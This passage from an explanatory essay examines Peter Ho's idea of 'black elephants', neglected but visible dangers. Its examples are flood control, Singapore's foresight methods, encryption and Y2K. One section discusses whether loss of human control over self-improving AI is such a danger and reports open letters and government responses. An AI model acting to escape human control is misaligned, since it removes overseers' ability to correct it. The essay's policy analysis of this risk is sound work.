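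The Dutch example is less encouraging than Ho suggests, because the spending he praised followed a catastrophe. He said himself that societies should not wait for a disaster before taking a risk seriously. It still shows that agreement can last for generations, perhaps because people living below sea level see the dykes and pumps every day.

In Thailand the sense of urgency faded sooner. Ho said in 2018 that the country had launched a "massive, but long-overdue" effort to control floods. Swiss Re's *A decade on, learning from Thailand's devastating 2011 floods* (2021) likewise says the country invested heavily. But Jamrussri, Toda and Tsubaki (2019), who studied flood control in the basin, wrote that Thailand had built no major defences since 2011 apart from emergency measures. Nagashima's evaluation helps explain the difference. Thailand built emergency works and, with Japanese help, set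 up a flood forecasting system that reduced the damage from a flood in 2014. But the body in charge of flood policy stopped functioning after the change of government that year, and several years of drought then made flood control a lower priority in the budget.

Ho's explanation would predict this, since a danger seems less pressing as the last disaster recedes. The hazard remains, however. Johnston, Wongkaweepairot and colleagues (2025), lawyers who advise insurers, reported that 639 mm of rain fell over three days in November 2025, well above the 2011 peak of 428 mm. The worst of that flooding was in the south of the country, so it did not test the defences on the Chao Phraya.

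Ho also recommended the British National Risk Register, a public document in which the government describes the main emergencies the country could face. He saw it as a way to start a national conversation about risk before a disaster. A register makes it harder for ministers to claim that nobody warned them, but it does not make them prepare. The British register had included an influenza pandemic for more than a decade before Covid-19, yet the country was still short of protective equipment in 2020.

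### Foresight in Singapore's government

Ho's other remedies are methods for officials. One is scenario planning, in which a team works out several plausible futures and asks how present policies would fare in each. The aim is to expose assumptions planners did not know they were making. The oil company Shell pioneered the method, and Ho credited it with helping Shell avoid the impact of the 1973 oil embargo. By 2017 Singapore had used it for about 20 years. In the lecture that Yong reported, Ho said the government runs a national exercise every few years, and ministries use the resulting scenarios as a common reference for their own plans.

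Scenario planning is broader than a contingency plan, which prepares for a defined event such as a hacked database. The CSF's handbook gives the example of longer lives, migration caused by climate change and new attitudes to work, which together might undermine a government's assumptions about economic growth. But Ho told McKinsey that the method was "clearly not enough", because it would not identify emerging problems that could become black swans. For those he recommended horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning software searches large amounts of data for trends that might turn into shocks. The CSF also gathers people from different backgrounds and asks what worries them.

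Horizon scanning suits black swans better than black elephants because it looks for weak signals, while the signs of a black elephant are already strong and people have failed to act on them. Finding more evidence will not help much if the obstacle is an election or a budget. Ho seems aware of the difficulty. When GovInsider asked how to get such warnings taken seriously, he called it "a perennial problem".

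Whole-of-government work, in which agencies share information and act together, comes closer to addressing that obstacle. Climate change affects transport, housing, energy and water, so a ministry that looks only at its own part can reasonably decide the rest is someone else's job. Singapore has set up central bodies to overcome this, including a climate change secretariat and, in 2015, a Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office. Ho still called the effort "Sisyphean", because information moves easily up and down a hierarchy but not across it.

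Ho wants the CSF to stay small and keep its freedom. GovInsider reported that it had about ten people, who looked for issues that the rest of the government had missed or not given priority. The unit reports to the head of the civil service, which gives its papers some weight, and Ho said that its position at the centre of government lets it "co-opt or direct" when it needs to. But he described its usual approach as "very gentle" and its motto as "tolerated but not embraced", and said that it never takes credit for a policy. This probably helps a small unit survive among large ministries, since officials are more likely to listen to colleagues who do not embarrass them. But a minister who would rather not deal with a black elephant can also ignore gentle advice.

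The flash floods that hit Orchard Road, Singapore's main shopping district, in 2010 are a useful test of these methods. Ho was head of the civil service until that year, the CSF was a year old, and scenario planning was well established. He later conceded that the government had missed the first warning signs of climate change. Officials investigated only when the floods persisted. They then found that rising temperatures had made the rain more intense, and realised that the drains needed upgrading. Ho said the question is "how long we take to respond".

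The Orchard Road floods resemble the Thai case on a smaller scale. Officials knew about climate change in general but had not worked out what it meant for a particular drainage system. That makes the first flood more a failure of imagination than a black elephant, though the flooding would have become one if the government had kept treating each flood as a freak event. Instead, the national water agency raised a stretch of the road, then built a diversion canal and an underground storage tank to relieve the main drain, completing both in 2018. The damage seems to have prompted this work, since Ho did not credit it to any scenario or scanning exercise.

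Some testimony suggests that foresight has changed decisions. Ho said in 2025 that the government's climate scenarios had led it to set up dedicated institutions for long-term planning. This is his most specific claim of influence, but he did not name the institutions. According to the CSF's handbook, futures projects also feed into long-term masterplans and policy reviews. Ho also argued that SARS, the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 had demonstrated the value of this kind of preparation. The CSF did not exist until 2009, so the first two are at most evidence for the older practice of scenario planning.

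All of these claims come from the unit or its adviser, and the CSF's habit of not taking credit makes them hard for outsiders to check. A dated record of a ministry changing a decision because of a scenario, before any damage forced it to act, would be more convincing evidence.

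## Artificial intelligence and other emerging technology

Ho has written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2015, but he does not call it a black elephant in any of his known speeches, articles or interviews. He has mostly described it as an opportunity with side effects that governments ought to manage.

### What Ho has said about AI

In *Wanted new pioneer generation*, Ho (2015) named AI among the technologies that would shape Singapore's next 50 years. He thought the country could "ride the wave", but expected some jobs to disappear and traditional ideas of privacy to come under strain, and he called for a public conversation about both. In *Governance in Complexity* (2019), a lecture on cities, he mentioned AI only as a tool for finding patterns in data, which could help officials plan infrastructure and public housing.

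Ho came closest to discussing an AI catastrophe in June 2018, at a defence technology summit in Singapore. Ho (2018) recalled a January 2015 open letter in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many other experts called for research on AI's effects on society. He said the signatories were concerned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He then remarked that "in the fevered imagination of some" AI could lead to killer robots and to Skynet, the self-aware network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films.

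Ho also warned against dismissing AI. He cited Amara's Law, named after the American futurist Roy Amara, which holds that people overestimate the effect of a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. As Ho described it, an invention first causes wild excitement about its possibilities and dangers. When not much happens for several years, sceptics call it hype, and around then the technology spreads everywhere and causes real disruption. He advised being wary of both the initial hype and the later scepticism.

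Amara's Law could help explain how a black elephant forms, though Ho did not draw the connection. If the first warnings about a technology come too early, people get used to hearing them without harm following, and may stop listening just before the danger becomes serious. But the law is only a rule of thumb. It gives no dates, so officials cannot use it to tell early hype from late scepticism. It also leaves out technologies that caused excitement and then failed, and anyone whose prediction has not come true can cite it to ask for more time.

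A year earlier, in the last of his four IPS-Nathan Lectures, Ho had objected to the idea that technology is an outside force that people can only prepare for. In the lecture, which appears in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight* (2019), he cited *Frankenstein* and the film *Ex Machina* as expressions of that fear. He offered Japan as a counterexample, because designers there have made robots soft and cuddly. That example offers little reassurance about a powerful AI system, whose behaviour matters more than its looks. But Ho's general point still bears on whether AI could be a black elephant, because inaction is a failing only if somebody could have acted, and he plainly thought that people could.

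In the 2019 interview with GovInsider, Ho gave AI as one of three examples of the "weak signals" that horizon scanners look for. People tend to look at technology for its economic opportunities, he said, "but you should be looking at where the downsides are as well". He thought this seemed obvious in hindsight, yet governments had only just begun to study how AI would affect jobs.

Ho called AI a weak signal, which should be nearly the opposite of a black elephant, but he uses these categories loosely. Climate change was also one of his three weak signals, and it was the interview's example of a black elephant, so AI could also be both. An obvious downside that governments neglect is close to a black elephant in substance, though Ho was talking about jobs and the economy, not about people losing control of AI.

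Ho's own unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, had started work on AI earlier than the governments he described. It began a series of conversations on the ethics and governance of AI in 2016. In 2018, the year of the "fevered imagination" remark, it held a workshop on AI risk with two Cambridge research centres. One of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), exists partly because a founder worried about AI escaping human control.

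Other likely sources contain no statement by Ho about AI and black elephants. Yu (2017), in *2016/17 IPS-Nathan Lectures*, summarised all four talks and mentioned black elephants only in the first, as a general idea. *Peter Ho's Menagerie*, the birthday volume, includes an essay on preparedness in the time of ChatGPT in a part headed "Gods in Silicon", but the contents list from its publisher, World Scientific, credits every chapter to someone other than Ho. In the November 2025 speech published by the Centre for Strategic Futures, Ho mentioned AI only in his closing lines, where he suggested that in an age of AI, imagination "may prove our most valuable contribution to governance".

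### Others who have used the phrase

One contributor to the birthday volume, the philosopher Price (2024), named the existential risk from AI as one of four personal elephants in *Calling Attention to Elephants* and ranked it highest for potential impact. The other three are a neglected idea in quantum physics, the claim that hereditary monarchy conscripts children, and cold fusion. Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and met Ho through it.

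Price uses the term differently from Ho. He means something in plain sight that most people fail to notice, with "blackness" as a measure of its potential impact. His definition doesn't require anyone to feign surprise. By that definition, AI risk was a black elephant for decades. Alan Turing spoke publicly about it in the early 1950s, yet in 2011 only a very small community of researchers studied it. When Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was due to lecture on the subject in Cambridge in 2012, some of his hosts worried that it was too "way out".

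Price attributes much of this neglect to scientists' concern for their reputations. Those who take up a fringe topic risk their standing, so most avoid it, and the topic stays on the fringe. CSER tried to counter this by associating AI risk with Cambridge's reputation, though Price concedes that it is hard to say how much this helped. Ho made a similar point about planners who fear looking unrealistic. Price's argument also explains why officials may receive few warnings to ignore.

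Price recalls that Ho, at a talk in Cambridge, advised telling people about an unwelcome danger in small steps, without exceeding what they can tolerate. This takes time, which is a drawback if the danger is close.

Price also argues that the more harm a danger could do, the more improbable it must be before anyone can responsibly ignore it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would reliably prevent a loss of 10,000. It is then worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 10,000, which is far below what most people would call likely. But a great many dangers pass this test, and a government cannot pay for precautions against all of them. Price uses the same reasoning to defend research on cold fusion, which mainstream scientists dismissed decades ago and on which a Google-funded programme reported mainly negative results. Because studying a risk is cheap, his argument is more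 convincing in the narrow form he gives it for AI, which is that people overlooked the need to *study* the risk.

Word Spy quotes a writer who called cybersecurity a "black elephant" in 2015. Stuff's *Could a grey swan event bring down AI* (2025) uses a related term, "grey swan", for a rare but foreseeable event that people fail to prepare for. As its title suggests, the article is about a shock to AI rather than a danger that AI creates.

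### Loss of human control over advanced AI

Ho has not applied his definition to the possibility that people lose control of highly capable AI systems, so any judgment about whether this is a black elephant goes beyond his claims. The danger is more visible than it was in 2011. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control.

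The employees' letter is more credible because its signatories, like bankers before 2008, have a financial reason to play down warnings. Their request to manage the pace runs against their apparent interest. Established companies may gain when new rules burden their rivals, but that is a stronger reason to doubt executives than ordinary staff.

Governments have done little compared with the scale of those warnings. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Burnham has proposed a further agreement,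 the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The missing signatures may be due more to competition than to a failure to see the risks. If only one country slows its AI industry, it falls behind its rivals and is still exposed to whatever they build.

Ho's definition requires a danger that everybody can see, but experts disagree about how large the danger from AI is and when it might arrive. In 2025 the Washington think tank Brookings observed in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* that policymakers tended to dismiss the danger as speculative and had moved away from it at that year's AI summit in Paris. Brookings thought this was right for the time being, because limited resources should go to more urgent AI risks, but added that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human-level intelligence. A 2023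 editorial in the journal Nature had gone further, telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price replied that the journal's editors could not possibly have the expertise to rule one out.

Brookings and Price disagree less than they seem to, because Brookings ranks the danger low for now without ruling it out. The important question between them is how long safeguards take to develop. Waiting would be sensible if researchers could produce them within months once highly capable systems were near. But if the work takes ten years, a government that waits for experts to agree on when such systems will arrive will start too late.

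Heads of government debate the risk from AI in public, so it is also odd to say that people are ignoring it. But governments can discuss a risk without acting on it, and Ho counts climate change as a black elephant despite decades of summits. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, argues that the response to AI is far weaker than the response to climate change, which has the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars in funding and mandatory company disclosures. For loss of control over AI, it finds little beyond "a handful of underfunded national AI Safety Institutes". The gap is real, but climate policy took forty years to build, and comparing budgets does not show how much funding either danger deserves.

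Loss of control has never fitted Ho's definition neatly. In 2011 hardly anyone mentioned the danger, but few people were aware of it. By 2026 many people could see it and were discussing it loudly, but the response is weak for now. Whether it becomes a black elephant depends partly on what leaders say if control does fail. Burnham, at least, could not claim that nobody had seen it coming, though he could still say that the particular failure was unforeseeable.

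### Encryption

Specialists had already agreed on a remedy for the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers were not expected to solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. NIST, the US standards agency, published replacement methods in 2024, but switching large systems over takes years.

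The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the urgency as an inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the current encryption in z years. The owner is already late if x + y > z. For example, a hospital that must keep records private for 10 years and needs 8 years to replace its systems is already late if attackers will be able to break its encryption in less than 18 years.

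On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

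In Mosca's terms, the discovery may have shortened z while x and y stayed the same. Officials knew that the old encryption had to be replaced, but they had expected quantum computers to set the deadline. The surprise excuses them only if preparing for quantum computers would have left them exposed to this discovery. The companies say it would not have, since the newer standards are unaffected. On that account, an organisation that never began to switch cannot blame AI.

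An organisation halfway through a sensible timetable has a better excuse, because it had based the timetable on estimates of when a quantum computer would arrive. Governments had not ignored the problem either, since they had developed the new standards. Encryption is at most a partial black elephant. The need to change it was visible and many organisations were slow to act, but their surprise at the cause is probably genuine. There was also some luck involved, because the AI models might instead have found a flaw in the new standards, which cryptographers had designed to resist quantum computers.

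### False alarms and the Y2K bug

If organisations now hurry to replace their encryption and no disaster follows, some people will conclude that the danger was exaggerated. The Y2K bug prompted the same argument. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent years and large sums on repairs, and the faults that occurred were mostly minor. Challenge calls Y2K a "red swan", a term coined by the catastrophe specialist Gordon Woo. The term does not specify whether the danger was never serious or the repairs removed it.

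If no disaster follows the precautions, that does not show whether they prevented one either. Let h be the chance, estimated beforehand, that disaster would strike without precautions, and let e be the chance that the precautions would stop it. If nothing happens, the probability that the precautions prevented a disaster is he/(1 − h + he). With h at 50% and e at 80%, that is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Someone who put h at only 10% would get about 8%. Both people still believe roughly what they believed before. If the precautions are certain to work, the formula gives exactly h, so the outcome is no evidence of whether disaster would have struck without them.

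Comparisons between countries are more useful. Italy did much less about Y2K than the United States and also had few serious failures, which counts against the largest fears. But Italian companies ran much of the same software, which suppliers had already repaired, so they may have benefited from other people's precautions. Engineers who set clocks forward in tests found faults before the date, which shows that the bug was real, though not that the faults would have added up to a catastrophe. Comparing countries will be harder still for advanced AI, because a few companies supply the same models to much of the world.

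False alarms also discourage preparation. GovInsider reported from its interview with Ho that politicians get no credit for problems they avoid. A minister who pays for a successful precaution may look foolish afterwards, which gives the next minister another reason to wait. Price argues that it is wrong to judge by the outcome, because a reckless driver who happens to hit nobody is still reckless.

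Governments cannot avoid false alarms altogether, so they have to decide whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents is a small enough burden to justify the doctors' approach. A long halt to AI development would be a far greater burden and could delay medical advances, so a government would need stronger evidence before imposing one.
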